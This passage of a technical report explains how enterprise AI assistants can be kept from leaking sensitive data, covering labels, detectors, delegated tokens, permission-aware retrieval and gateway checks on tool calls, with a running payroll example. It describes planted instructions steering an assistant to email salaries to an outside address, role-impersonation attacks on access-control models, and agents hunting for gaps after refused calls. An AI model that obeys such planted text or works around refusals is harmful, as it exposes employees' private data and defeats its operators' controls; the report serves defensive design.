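| Confidential | A loss to the company or a client | An unsigned contract |
| Restricted | Serious harm to people, or a breach of the law | Salary records |

The labels have an order, so software can compare them. A mixed document gets the strictest label of any of its parts, so a forty-page Internal report with one salary table is Restricted. This is safe, but it makes the other pages as hard to use as the table. The company can reduce this problem by splitting documents into passages and labelling each separately. The split must keep a table's headings with its rows, because a column of numbers without its heading no longer looks like pay data.

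People find these levels hard to apply. In *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), two annotators checked 510 pieces of personal information in synthetic text. Agreement was above 99% on the kind of information, but 90.5% on whether its sensitivity was high, medium or low. Most of the agreement on sensitivity could have arisen by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement. A company should therefore define each label with a list of concrete examples, and add a fifth level only if it would treat that data differently.

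### Patterns and checksums

The cheapest detector is a pattern, such as "sixteen digits, with or without spaces" for a payment card. Many order numbers fit the same pattern, so the detector also applies the Luhn test, which uses the check digit at the end of every card number. Starting from the right, it doubles every second digit and subtracts 9 from any result above 9. It then adds up all the digits, and a valid card number gives a total divisible by 10. Here is the calculation for a number that payment companies publish for testing:

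```
Card number:     5 5 5 5   5 5 5 5   5 5 5 5   4 4 4 4
After doubling:  1 5 1 5   1 5 1 5   1 5 1 5   8 4 8 4
Sums:               12        12        12        24     Total: 60
```

The total is 60, so the number passes. If the last digit were 5, the total would be 61 and the number would fail. A random sixteen-digit number passes one time in ten, so the test removes about 90% of the false positives from such numbers.

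The same strictness produces false negatives. If someone mistypes one digit of a real card number, the test rejects it, and the other fifteen digits stay in the text undetected. Patterns also miss data in unusual formats. *Mind the Gap* (Zafar and Nowaczyk, 2026) tested Presidio, a widely used open-source detector that combines patterns with a model for names. Presidio found 90% of card numbers in tidy sentences and 70% in messy ones, with missing punctuation, abbreviations and typing errors. It found every US social security number in both, because people write these more consistently.

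Pattern matching can find bank account and national insurance numbers in a payroll file, but it is of little use for salaries, which have no check digit or distinctive format. The figure 64,000 could be someone's pay, a budget or a number of customers.

### Named-entity recognition

A named-entity recogniser is a statistical model that marks the names of people, places and organisations in a text, and it can find names that are on no list. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested the benefit of adding one on 100 synthetic CVs containing 900 personal details. Pattern matching and a search for the applicant's own name caught 88.9% of the details but missed the name of every referee. With a recogniser added, the system caught all of them and took about 13 milliseconds per CV, a negligible delay next to the nine seconds of a typical language-model call. The perfect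 score is weaker evidence, because all the CVs had the same layout and the referees had only five different names between them.

Finding every sensitive item is harder in longer documents. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, generated 1,000 contracts, letters, personnel documents and medical summaries in UK English. The best existing tool, GLiNER Guard, hid 95.4% of identification numbers and 88.9% of names, addresses and organisations. But the documents contained about 26 items each on average, and the tool left at least one complete item visible in 58% of them. It sometimes hid a full name in the body of a letter but missed a shorter form in the signature. Beskorovainyi's own system, which hides every later mention of a name once it has found one, cut the 58% to 0.2%. But he developed it on documents from the same generator, so it would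 probably do worse on a company's own files.

Some of the best evidence on real text comes from medicine. In *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification*, Kuo, Soltan and colleagues (2025) tested nine systems on 3,650 records from a UK hospital group, which clinicians had annotated by hand. Microsoft's Azure service did best overall, finding 95.0% of the identifying words, while one clinician found 98.6% of those another had marked. Almost all the names belonged to hospital staff, so the test is weak evidence of how well the systems find patients' names.

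Another product, AnonCAT, at first found only 24% of telephone numbers because it didn't recognise the hospital's internal extensions. Training on local examples raised this to 99%, but its success with names fell from 98% to 79%. A company that adjusts a detector to its own formats should therefore repeat the whole test afterwards.

Recognisers also depend on nearby words. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's free detector found 98% of personal information on a standard benchmark. In a separate test, it found 92% of telephone numbers when the words before them indicated a telephone number, but 32% when the number stood alone. This matters for spreadsheets, where numbers are often far from their heading. None of the filter's eight categories covers pay, so it could find the names in Dana's file, but another check would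 have to establish that the figures beside them are salaries.

### Matching against company records

A company can supply that check from its own records. The engine can take a list of names and salaries from the payroll system and treat any text that puts a listed name next to that person's salary as Restricted. This check is deterministic and catches the most important figures in Dana's request, but it misses nicknames, rounded amounts and anyone who joined after the list was last updated. A looser method compares the meaning of a passage with that of known company documents. It can catch a paraphrase but also flags harmless text on the same subject.

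*SafeGPT* (Desai, Tang and colleagues, January 2026) describes a system that checks text in three steps. It first looks for patterns such as card numbers and passwords for software services, then runs a recogniser trained on company data. Finally, it compares the text with a map of concepts drawn from internal documents, a looser method that costs more to run than the first two. Separate checks examine the model's answers.

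According to the paper's summary, 92% of the system's alarms were correct and it caught 87% of violations. The detailed results are weaker. On synthetic prompts containing personal information, SafeGPT caught 70% of violations with no false positives, while patterns alone caught 66.7%. Removing the recogniser or the comparison with company documents did not change the 70% figure, but removing the patterns reduced it to 15%.

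A second set of synthetic prompts imitated work in healthcare, finance and product development, where the comparison with company documents should have helped most. The published percentages correspond to the following counts.

| Method | Violations caught, of 22 | Harmless prompts flagged, of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| List of forbidden keywords | 22 | 14 |
| Patterns alone | 15 | 14 |
| SafeGPT | 15 | 22 |
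| Recogniser alone | 6 | 0 |

SafeGPT caught no more than pattern matching did, and it flagged more than three quarters of the harmless prompts. Desai and colleagues explain that its comparison by meaning reacted to company terms in innocent contexts, and say they deliberately chose to block too much rather than too little. The test used only 50 prompts, so the exact rates are uncertain, but a simple keyword list caught more and flagged fewer harmless prompts. The results support using patterns and give no reason yet to rely on matching by meaning.

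### A language model as judge

The most expensive detector is a language model that reads the text and decides how sensitive it is. It can recognise information that has no fixed form, such as a remark about someone's illness. Vats and colleagues compared five detectors on 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77% of the most sensitive items, including health, religion and criminal offences, while Presidio found 7%. For partial mentions, such as initials or the last digits of a number, Sonnet found 84% and Presidio 2%. The test covered 51 kinds of information, many of which Presidio hardly detects, so the gap would be smaller for a company that mainly needs to find names and account numbers.

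Small models that a company can run cheaply are less reliable. In Kuo and colleagues' hospital test, Llama-3-8B found 99% of identifying words, but more than 90% of what it removed was harmless, including diagnoses. Gemma-7b added invented medical history to the records. Zafar and Nowaczyk found that Qwen2.5-3B identified only 54% of card numbers correctly in messy text, mostly because it mistook the others for social security numbers. That confusion does no harm if the engine hides both. More seriously, the model returned unreadable output for 14 of 560 messages. An engine that treated this as "nothing found" would let all their contents through.

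Models also have trouble with long lists of people, such as an engineering payroll. In *PII-Bench* (2025), which tests whether models can pick out the personal details relevant to a question, accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1 fell from 0.85 to 0.52 when a text described more than five people.

The judge also introduces risks. It reads the same text as the assistant, so an instruction planted in that text may influence its verdict. If another company hosts the judge, asking whether a file is sensitive discloses the file to that company. *SurrogateShield* (2026) raises this objection to cloud detection services in general and runs all its detection locally.

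A sensible engine therefore reads the stored label first, runs lightweight detectors next and calls a judge only if the data's sensitivity is still unclear. Dana's payroll records already have the strictest label, so the engine can establish their sensitivity without running a detector.

### What the engine can do with a label

Once the engine has a label, the rules determine how to handle the data. For Dana's request, that decision affects both the risk and the quality of the summary.

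| Response | What the model receives | Effect on Dana's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | All names and salaries | Complete, but a later mistake can expose anyone's pay |
| Redact the names | Salaries, with the same mark in place of every name | Correct totals, but no way to tell whether two rises went to one person |
| Redact names and salaries | Almost nothing of use | No summary of pay is possible |
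| Replace names with reversible tokens | Salaries for "PERSON_1", "PERSON_2" and so on | Correct totals, and the engine can restore the names in Dana's own copy |
| Route to a model hosted in-house | All names and salaries, on the company's own machines | Complete, if the in-house model is good enough |
| Refuse | Nothing | Dana has to write the summary by hand |

A reversible token is a numbered placeholder for a name. The company keeps the table that links each number to a name, and software uses it to restore the names in the model's answer. Each person must always get the same token. In Yashwant and colleagues' system, "Andre Kowalczyk" and "Andre" became different tokens, so a model that counted employees by their tokens would get the wrong total. Tokens based on employee numbers would avoid this in payroll data.

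Beskorovainyi tested whether tokens survive a model's rewriting. Two models wrote summaries and letters from UK documents, and the software restored all but one token across 760 answers. In Russian, where names change their endings, it restored about 95% of the name tokens correctly. The models also invented some tokens that stood for nobody, which software cannot restore. *SurrogateShield* instead replaces names with realistic substitutes, which makes the text read more naturally. This is riskier for an audit, because a substitute that the software fails to change back looks like a real employee.

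The engine needs a separate rule for restoring names. It may put them back into Dana's reply, but if it does so in every outgoing text, the auditor will receive the names the tokens had hidden.

Routing by sensitivity means choosing the model by the strictest label in the request. Public and Internal text might go to an outside provider, and Restricted text only to a model on the company's own servers. This keeps salaries away from the provider but doesn't stop the in-house model from proposing an email to the planted address. The logs need protection too, because systems often store whole prompts for debugging. Some research systems split a single task between a local and a remote model. One of them, PAPILLON, does this to limit the information the remote model receives.

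SafeGPT varies its response with the risk. It blocks a prompt that contains a live software password and asks the user to remove it, warns the user about medium risks, and replaces an unreleased project's name with a placeholder. A better option for Dana's request is to have the payroll database calculate the totals itself, so the individual records never need to reach a model.

### Harmless items in combination

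Removing names may not hide who someone is. In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) cite a finding from 2000 that postcode area, date of birth and sex together identify 87% of Americans. To test how well software handles such combinations, they generated conversations about fictional people with realistic US census details and ran the conversations through 12 anonymisation tools. A language model then tried to identify each person. It succeeded if it recovered a detail such as a name or address, or enough other details that fewer than five people in the country were likely to share them.

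The attempts succeeded for 44% of people on average when the text stated the details plainly, and for 69% when it stated them in unusual forms. Krčo and colleagues chose people who were easy to single out, so the rates would be lower for the general population. In the plainly worded texts, the tools usually removed names and addresses, and most of the remaining risk came from details such as occupation and marital status.

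In one method that did much better, a language model repeatedly rewrote the text while another tried to identify the person. This reduced the success rate of those attempts on the plain texts to 2% with an exact list of the details to hide, but the rate was 56% with Presidio's general list. A company should therefore make its own list of what identifies its staff. For an engineering department, this might include job title, office, start date and periods of leave. Job title and office alone may be enough for everyone in the building to recognise the only database specialist in the Leeds office.

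The strictest-label rule can't detect this problem, because three Internal facts still give an Internal result. The engine also needs rules for combinations, such as one that labels a salary, job title and office together as Restricted even without a name. It must apply these rules to everything the model has read in the session, since the facts may come from different files.

Totals can combine in the same way. Suppose the annual payroll for engineering is £2,460,000 for 41 people in March and £2,528,000 for 42 people in April. If one person joined and nobody else's pay changed, the newcomer earns £68,000. The auditor may receive either total, but anyone who has both can work out one person's salary.

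### The Copilot fault CW1226324

Even correct labels can fail to protect data, as a fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat showed in early 2026. Copilot Chat answers questions by searching a user's emails and documents, and administrators can write a rule that stops it from processing anything labelled Confidential. Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) shows how the rule should work, using a labelled email about an invented "Project Bunny". When asked about the project, Copilot replied that it could find an internal reference but could not disclose the content.

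On 21 January 2026, customers reported that Copilot Chat was summarising labelled emails despite such a rule. Microsoft acknowledged the problem on 3 February in service advisory CW1226324 and attributed it to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders did not appear to be affected. On 10 February, Microsoft reported that it was rolling out a fix. The advisory received little attention until BleepingComputer wrote about it two weeks after it appeared, according to The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*. Microsoft did not say in the advisory whether the fault was new or had always existed.

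In a reply published in Neowin's *Microsoft is uploading your confidential emails to Copilot for summarization*, Microsoft said the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". It said its access controls had stayed intact, but acknowledged that Copilot should have excluded the protected emails. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* objected that users' permissions were never in question, because the rule restricted what the AI could process.

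The emails were the users' own, so no employee was reading another's mail. But a company may have good reason to let Dana read a salary email but keep it from her assistant, which could copy the figures into an unlabelled summary. The customers had written that restriction down, but the software did not apply it to two folders.

The emails had the right label and the rule was right, but a label protects data only on paths where an enforcement point reads it. Anderson's requirement that the check must always run applies here to data on its way into the model. A company can create the same gap through its own settings. In *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, Bertram (2026) warns that a file can have a "Highly Confidential" label while no rule for Copilot refers to that label. He also shows that files users upload directly into a prompt can bypass the block.

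The safest design sends all text, whatever its source, through one enforcement point before it enters the context, and leaves out any item without a recorded decision. If the developers forget a folder, its emails will be missing from the assistant's answers, and users will complain. The company should also put a labelled test message in every place the assistant can search, including sent mail, drafts, attachments and uploads, and ask the assistant about each one after every software update.

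## How does the user's role decide what the model may read?

A sensitivity label shows how much harm a leaked file would do, but not whether Dana may read it. That depends on who she is, which the engine can't establish from the conversation because anyone can type "I am the head of payroll".

### How identity reaches the engine

When Dana logs in, the company's login system checks her password and issues a token, a short digital record of who she is. The system signs the token with a secret key. Other systems can verify the signature with a matching public key, and the verification fails if anyone has changed a single character. The token for her salary query might look like this:

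```
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "aud": "https://payroll.company.example",
  "exp": 1796470200,
  "sub": "dana",
  "role": "PayrollAnalyst",
  "departments": ["engineering"],
  "scope": "payroll.read",
  "act": { "sub": "company-assistant" }
}
```

The first three fields give the system that issued the token, the system that should accept it and the time it expires. The "sub" field identifies Dana, and "scope" limits what the token can be used for. *RFC 8693*, a 2020 internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines the "act" field, which shows that the assistant is acting for Dana, an arrangement called delegation. Under the alternative, impersonation, the token names only Dana, and the payroll system can't tell her from the assistant. If the assistant ran a strange query, the log would attribute it to Dana.

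The assistant's ordinary software attaches the token to each request it sends to the gateway. The token stays out of the model's context, so the model can't alter it. The gateway verifies the signature and expiry time, then passes the role and departments to the decision point, which applies the company's rules. The decision doesn't change if Dana claims to be the finance director or someone plants a claim to administrator rights, because the engine takes no facts about identity from text.

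A token records the role Dana had when it was issued. If she leaves payroll at noon, a token that lasts until evening still lists her as a payroll analyst. Short lifetimes reduce this problem (one example in the standard lasts 60 seconds), and for Restricted data the engine can also look up her current role in the company directory. Cancelling access is harder when software has exchanged the first token for others, because under the standard the new tokens don't automatically expire with the old one. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, describes revocation across chains of agents as largely unsolved. Limiting how many operations each token allows is a partial remedy, because it reduces the damage that can be done before access is cancelled.

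### Whose rights the assistant uses

An assistant can read files with the user's rights, the rights of its own service account (an account that belongs to a program), or only the rights that both accounts share.

| The assistant reads with | What it can reach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's rights | Everything Dana can open | Includes private mail and old projects unrelated to the task |
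| Its own service account | Everything the account can open, whoever asks | Users can obtain files they couldn't open themselves |
| The overlap of the two | Only what both Dana and the assistant may open | The company has to maintain two sets of permissions |

For an assistant that answers people's requests, the safest choice is to allow only what both the user and the assistant have permission to read. Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* calls this overlap the "effective permission" of an application that acts for a user. In an example from Microsoft, an application can read every file in an organisation, but when it acts for a user named Tom, it can read only the files Tom can already open. The assistant's own permissions also limit what users can reach through it. If Dana's company never lets the assistant read disciplinary records, even the head of personnel can't use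 it to see them.

Some jobs, such as a nightly check for missing payslips, have no user and need a service account. Microsoft warns that permissions for such accounts carry the most privacy risk because they work with nobody signed in. Its preview documentation for agents, *Agent 365 Identity*, describes how an agent can use its own identity for scheduled work and a user's delegated token for that user's files. A company can give the nightly job an account that reads only payslip dates and prevent the assistant from using that account.

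Delegation across several products is still awkward. The draft standard *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that existing standards provide the "act" field but no consistent way to use it across different kinds of token. But South considers the existing standards adequate within one company that has one login system.

### The confused deputy

The danger of a broad service account is older than language models. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) describes the original case, in which a compiler had permission to write usage statistics into a system directory that also held the billing file. A user who had no right to change the billing file named it as the destination for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it.

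This case has four elements: the user lacks a privilege, the deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy exercises the privilege as a result. All four can occur in a company assistant. Suppose Sam, an engineer, asks what his manager earns. The payroll system would deny Sam access to the file, but it allows the assistant's search because the assistant uses a service account that can read everything. The search returns the record, and the model puts the figure in its answer.

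If the assistant can read only what Sam can read, it has no extra privilege to misuse for him. This limit doesn't stop the planted instruction, because Dana and her assistant are allowed to read the salary records. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) treats two requirements separately: information must stay within permission boundaries, and instructions must come from authenticated sources. Checking Dana's role helps meet only the first requirement.

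*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how the problem grows when one agent hands work to another. A user lets an agent read an inbox to summarise invoices. One email contains a payment request, which the agent forwards to a finance agent without the read-only limit. The payment service receives valid credentials and pays. To prevent this, the first agent should exchange its token for a narrower one before each handover, so that the payment service receives a read-only token.

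### Permission-aware retrieval

Most of what an assistant reads comes from a search, so the search has to respect permissions. The usual design works as follows:

1. An indexing program reads the company's files, splits them into passages and stores each passage with a copy of the file's access control list (ACL), which names the people and groups who may read it.
2. When Dana makes a request, the engine takes her identity from the token and her groups from the directory.
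3. The search considers only passages whose list includes her or one of her groups, and returns the best matches.
4. The engine checks those few matches again at the source before their text enters the context.

The indexing program needs a broad account to do its work, but the assistant should never use that account.

Some systems skip the restriction in the third step, search everything and remove forbidden passages afterwards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates this as the easiest method to build and the weakest, because any forbidden passage the filter misses reaches the model. Filtering afterwards can also make answers worse. If nine of the ten best matches for Sam's question are payroll files, the filter leaves only one passage. The next ten matches might include a public pay scale that answers his question, which a search restricted from the start would find.

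Filtering before the search also has a drawback, since a change to a file's permissions affects every stored passage from that file. A third method keeps separate indexes for separate groups. This isolates the data well but duplicates files, and the number of indexes grows quickly with the number of group combinations. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* combines all three methods in a worked example about an insurance officer who may see some claims and not others. The example uses a restricted search, a second filter after it, and a separate index for the most sensitive material. Dana's company could do the same, with a separate index for Restricted files.

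Some researchers have used a language model as the filter. *ARBITER* (2025) asks a model whether a passage suits the user's role. It reached 85% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.89, which the paper acknowledges is not yet good enough for deployment. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting retrieval systems, reports that a simple fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94 in the same comparison. If the company already has a list of who may read a file, asking a model to guess who is on it only adds errors.

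### When the permissions are wrong

A filter can apply a list correctly and still expose data if the list is out of date. Suppose the payroll manager removes a contractor from a file on Monday, but the indexing program next copies permissions on Thursday. For three days the search will treat the contractor as a permitted reader. The second check at the source prevents this, and it adds little work because it covers only the ten matches, not the whole index. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review, also favours verifying permissions again just before text reaches the model. The second check can't fix the opposite error, where the search leaves out a file that a person has since gained access to.

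Storing groups in the index instead of individual names also helps. When Dana changes teams, only the directory needs updating, not the passages. But errors in the stored data can still defeat the filter. *Protection Is Not One Event* reports that some defences for retrieval systems remained vulnerable when researchers randomly corrupted 5% to 10% of document labels.

An access list in the source system may also let in too many people. Someone might have shared a folder of salary reviews with all staff years ago, and nobody noticed because nobody knew where to look. An assistant that searches every file an employee can read will find the folder as soon as that employee asks about pay. Before an assistant goes live, the company should look for files whose label and access list conflict, such as a Restricted file that hundreds of people can open. The engine can leave these files out of the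 search until their owner confirms the list.

### Everyone who receives the output

Checking Dana's permissions is enough when only Dana reads the answer, but her request also includes an email to the auditor, who has far fewer permissions. South gives a similar example in which a chief financial officer lets an agent answer questions in a chat channel. The agent can read salary data because the officer can, so it may reveal salaries to everyone in the channel. South found no standard way to limit an agent to the permissions that all channel members share.

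Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, a paper from Microsoft, propose a rule for this situation. They demonstrate that assistants can leak confidential data to a correspondent when they don't check that correspondent's permissions, and that this can happen even if the user reviews the draft before sending it. Under their rule, a document may enter the context only if everyone who will receive the output may read it. If P is the set of those participants and ACL(d) is the set of people who may read document d, the admissible documents are

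```
{ d : P ⊆ ACL(d) }
```

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". P includes any colleague Dana copies into the email and, for a shared document, everyone who can open it. The table below applies the rule to files the assistant might retrieve for Dana.

| Document | Who may read it | Reply to Dana alone | Email to the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering salary records | Payroll analysts for engineering | Admitted | Excluded |
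| Board pay file | The board | Excluded | Excluded |
| Staff handbook | All employees | Admitted | Excluded |
| Last year's audit letter | Payroll staff and the auditor | Admitted | Admitted |
| Published annual report | Anyone | Admitted | Admitted |

For the email, P contains Dana and the auditor. The auditor isn't on the access list for the salary records, so the model never receives them and cannot reveal them, even if it reads a planted instruction to do so. The rule also excludes harmless material such as the staff handbook.

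The engine must know the recipients before retrieval begins. It can look up an auditor's address in the contracts register, for example, and it should refuse any address the model adds later unless that person may also read everything already in the context. To check this, the engine must track who may read the data as the session goes on.

### Releasing totals to the auditor

If the engine applies the rule strictly, Dana can't complete the task, because the totals come from records the auditor may not read. Bhatt and colleagues allow one exception, when the user reviews the assistant's drafts. The user may then explicitly consent to the use of a document that some recipients can't open. The engine must still exclude the document if the assistant sends messages without review.

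Consent makes sense for Dana's own notes, but the salary records aren't hers to release. The company has already decided that the auditor may receive totals but nothing on named people, and Dana's agreement can't override that. Approving a finished draft is also not the same as consenting to its sources, because a reader who saw only the draft could miss the demonstrated leaks.

The company can instead create a new document that contains only the totals and has its own access list. This takes several steps:

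- The payroll database calculates the totals itself, with a fixed query.
- A deterministic check confirms that each total covers enough people, and that nobody can work out a salary by subtracting it from a total the company released earlier.
- Someone with authority over payroll data approves the release and records the recipient, the purpose and an end date.
- The engine gives the new document a label of its own, perhaps Confidential, and an access list of payroll staff and the auditor.

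The table of totals then satisfies the rule, and the assistant can use it to write the email. The approver doesn't need to act every quarter, because a standing approval could cover quarterly totals for departments of at least ten people, sent to the appointed auditor until the contract ends.

Dana may still want a more detailed summary for herself. The engine should produce it in a separate session with her as the only participant, because if one session produced both summaries, the individual records read for hers could end up in the auditor's copy.

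### Models trained on company documents

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a company's documents, which can teach it internal terms and formats. But it can lead the model to repeat or paraphrase confidential material to people who aren't allowed to read the originals. A retrieval filter can't prevent this, because the information is in the model itself.

Bhatt and colleagues extend their rule to training by letting a person use a fine-tuned model only if that person may read every document in its training data. A diagram can show this with documents on one side, people on the other, and a line from each document to everyone who may read it. A model is safe for a group if every person in the group has a line to every training document. Mathematicians call such a fully connected set a biclique.

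If an administrator chooses the group first, the engine selects every document that all its members may read. If the administrator has no group in mind, the company wants a large set of documents that many people may read in full. Finding the largest such combination of documents and people is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast on every large case. Bhatt and colleagues use a shortcut that takes each distinct access list and collects all the documents that everyone on it may read. It then adds anyone else who may read all those documents. It considers only the sets above a minimum size and picks the one with the highest number of documents multiplied by number of people.

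In a hypothetical company with 100 staff and 1,000 documents, everyone may read 200 of the documents, the ten people in personnel and payroll may read another 300, and only the six in payroll may read the remaining 500.

| Starting access list | Training documents | People who may use the model | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 200 | 100 | 20,000 |
| Personnel and payroll | 500 | 10 | 5,000 |
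| Payroll only | 1,000 | 6 | 6,000 |

The shortcut picks the model that all staff can use, which was not trained on payroll documents. If the company requires a model trained on at least 400 documents, the shortcut picks the payroll model, which 94 people can't use. Training a model on more documents generally means fewer people can use it. A separate model for each person would avoid this tradeoff but would cost far too much.

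Microsoft sells an early version of this method in Copilot Tuning, which lets companies fine-tune models on their own data. When a recipient is outside the company, like the auditor, there may be no fine-tuned model that everyone involved is allowed to use. The system must then use a general model that was not trained on the company's data.

Changes to permissions remain an open problem. If the owner of one training document removes Dana from its access list, she should lose access to the whole model, unless the company trains another without that document. Bhatt and colleagues also considered differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any single record can affect a model. It still allows some leakage, and it protects a single record better than it protects a confidential policy that appears in hundreds of documents.

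### Teaching the model about roles

Other researchers want the model itself to adjust its answers to the user's role. In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025) built two imaginary organisations with 20 roles each. In one, every employee reports to the chief executive, and the other has four departments with managers. For each organisation, they adapted one set of questions from an existing collection and generated another with a language model. Each set had 6,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples, half of them unauthorised. Software added the user's role to each question.

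A small classifier was the most accurate system on the existing questions, at 90.0%. On the synthetic questions, the most accurate was a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to output only whether to grant access, at 89.3%. Both rejected almost every request from a role that didn't exist in the organisation. But when a real employee asked for something outside their role, as Sam did, the classifier wrongly granted the request 18.9% of the time and the Llama model 25.2%. Models trained to write the answer or refusal directly were less accurate.

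In a separate test, some questions included false claims of authority. A model handled 70% of these correctly, and 87% after training on similar examples. A token-based check wouldn't be affected by such claims. Almheiri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how to change roles after training, so a company that reorganises a department might have to retrain its model. They also did not test their models with retrieved documents.

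Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, avoid training altogether. They work with activations, the lists of numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. For the same question, these numbers form distinct clusters under different permissions. The method averages a few examples for each department to get a reference point, or anchor. During a session, it measures how far the current activations are from the anchor for the user's department. If they are close, the model answers normally, and if they are very far away, the system refuses. In between, it moves the activations h towards the user's anchor and slightly away from the others:

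```
new h = h + 0.6 × (own anchor − h) − 0.02 × sum of (other anchor − h)
```

Zhang and colleagues tested this on three models with a set of 11,000 synthetic questions about five departments. The violation rate was 0.5% to 0.9%, compared with 1.8% to 3.3% when the rules were only in the prompt. The measure counts restricted terms in the answer, so it may miss a paraphrase. When users pretended to have another role, 8% to 10% of attempts succeeded. If attempts were independent, a success rate of 9% would give an employee a 61% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. The method slowed responses by 10% to 25%. It may work less well where departments legitimately share information or where an answer combines facts from several of them. The tests covered only single questions, so they don't show whether a user could collect restricted facts over a longer conversation.

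In *PERMIT*, the same group (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later tested a method that does require some training. It learns a small set of adjustments to the activations for each permission level and leaves the model itself unchanged. The study used about 16,000 documents from a simulated hospital with four roles, each with four levels of access. The restricted facts were already in the context, which makes this a harder test than blocking a file. With the rules in the prompt, one model leaked restricted facts in 9.0% of cases and another in 42.2%. With the main version of PERMIT, these rates fell to 0.0% and 2.5%. When users tried to persuade the first model to ignore its restrictions, it leaked in 1.0% of cases.

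### Access control or a role-aware model

The best argument for access control is that a model can't reveal a document it has never received. This holds for every prompt, including untested ones. An auditor can check it from a list of the files that entered the context, and permission changes take effect without retraining. None of the role-aware methods offers the same guarantee. Even the 0.0% in the *PERMIT* test covers only the examples tested, and Sun and colleagues say that they provide no formal guarantee.

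The best argument for role-aware models is that permission to read a document doesn't limit how the model uses it once it is in the context. Dana is allowed to read every salary record, but an answer to a question about totals doesn't need to name anyone. *Protection Is Not One Event* similarly argues that a system that never retrieves a forbidden document may still disclose too much from a permitted one. Access control is also crude when one document mixes material for different readers. The participants rule would exclude the whole document, whereas a role-aware model might use the permitted part.

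A company can get some of that precision without relying on the model by splitting documents into passages and having the database return only the permitted columns. This works for payroll tables but not for a manager's note in which one sentence mentions both a project and an illness. A role-aware model could reduce leaks from such notes after access control has decided who may receive them. Sun and colleagues recommend using their model this way. The company would have to run the model itself, because adjusting activations requires access to the model's internals. The published tests used small open models of about eight billion parameters or fewer.

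## How does the engine decide on a single tool call?

Access control limits what the model can read, but the assistant can still misuse records that Dana is allowed to see. The main control on its actions is the gateway, which holds each tool call until the decision point returns a decision. Amazon made this control generally available in AgentCore on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

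### One email through the gateway

Suppose the model has finished the auditor's summary and proposes this call:

```
send_email(
  to:   "accounts@auditor.example",
  cc:   "",
  body: "Engineering salaries rose by 2.8% last quarter ..."
)
```

The agent's software forwards the call to the gateway with the token from Dana's login. The gateway verifies the token and combines its claims and the model's arguments into one request. AWS's *Policy Overview* explains how AgentCore fills in the four parts of a Cedar request. For Dana's email, those parts would be as follows.

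| Part of the request | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Dana, with her role and departments | The login system, through the token |
| Action | send_email | The model, which chose the tool |
| Resource | The gateway itself | The company's configuration |
| Context | The address, copy field and message text | The model, which wrote the arguments |

If the decision is Allow, the gateway passes the call to the mail tool and returns the result to the model. If it is Deny, the mail tool never runs and the model receives an error message.

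The engine can trust the token's claims, which the model can't alter, but a planted instruction can influence any argument the model writes. A rule can still safely check the address in the "to" field, because the mail tool will use that same address. An argument that only asserts a fact gives no protection, because a planted instruction could get the model to set a field such as "manager_approved" to "true". The rule must also cover every field that has an effect, because checking "to" but not "cc" would let the planted address through.

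AgentCore's Cedar rules can use the tool's arguments and the token's claims but not other facts about the request, and they can't define new kinds of entity, according to AWS's *policy schema constraints*. So the company couldn't use the recipient groups from its earlier Cedar rules in AgentCore. It could write the auditor's address into the rule and update it whenever the auditor changes. A better choice is an "email_auditor" tool that has no address field and looks up the address in the contracts register.

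### Hidden tools and refused calls

An agent usually starts by requesting a list of available tools. The AgentCore gateway leaves out any tool that, under the rules, the user could never call. The list for Dana's assistant might include tools for payroll queries and email, but not one for changing salaries. If the model guessed the missing tool's name and tried to call it, the gateway would still refuse.

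The gateway makes this list before it receives the arguments for a call. It therefore includes a tool if the rules could permit at least one call to it, according to AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore*. For example, "send_email" appears on Dana's list even though the rules forbid sending to most addresses.

When the gateway refuses a call, its error message affects what the model tries next. AWS's example message states only that no policy applied. A message such as "use email_auditor for audit material" would direct the model to a permitted alternative. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for another way after a refusal. This is useful if the other way is permitted, but the agent may instead find a gap in the rules. Claude Code's automatic approval mode therefore stops and asks a person after three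 refusals in a row or twenty in a session, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

AgentCore's gateway connects agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that also lets a server offer files and ready-made prompts. The gateway's rules cover only the tools, and it always lets the files and prompts through. A payroll file offered this way would reach the model unchecked, so the company should provide salary data only through tools. Before the company enforces new rules, it can run them in a mode that logs each decision without blocking anything.

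### Four checks on an airline agent

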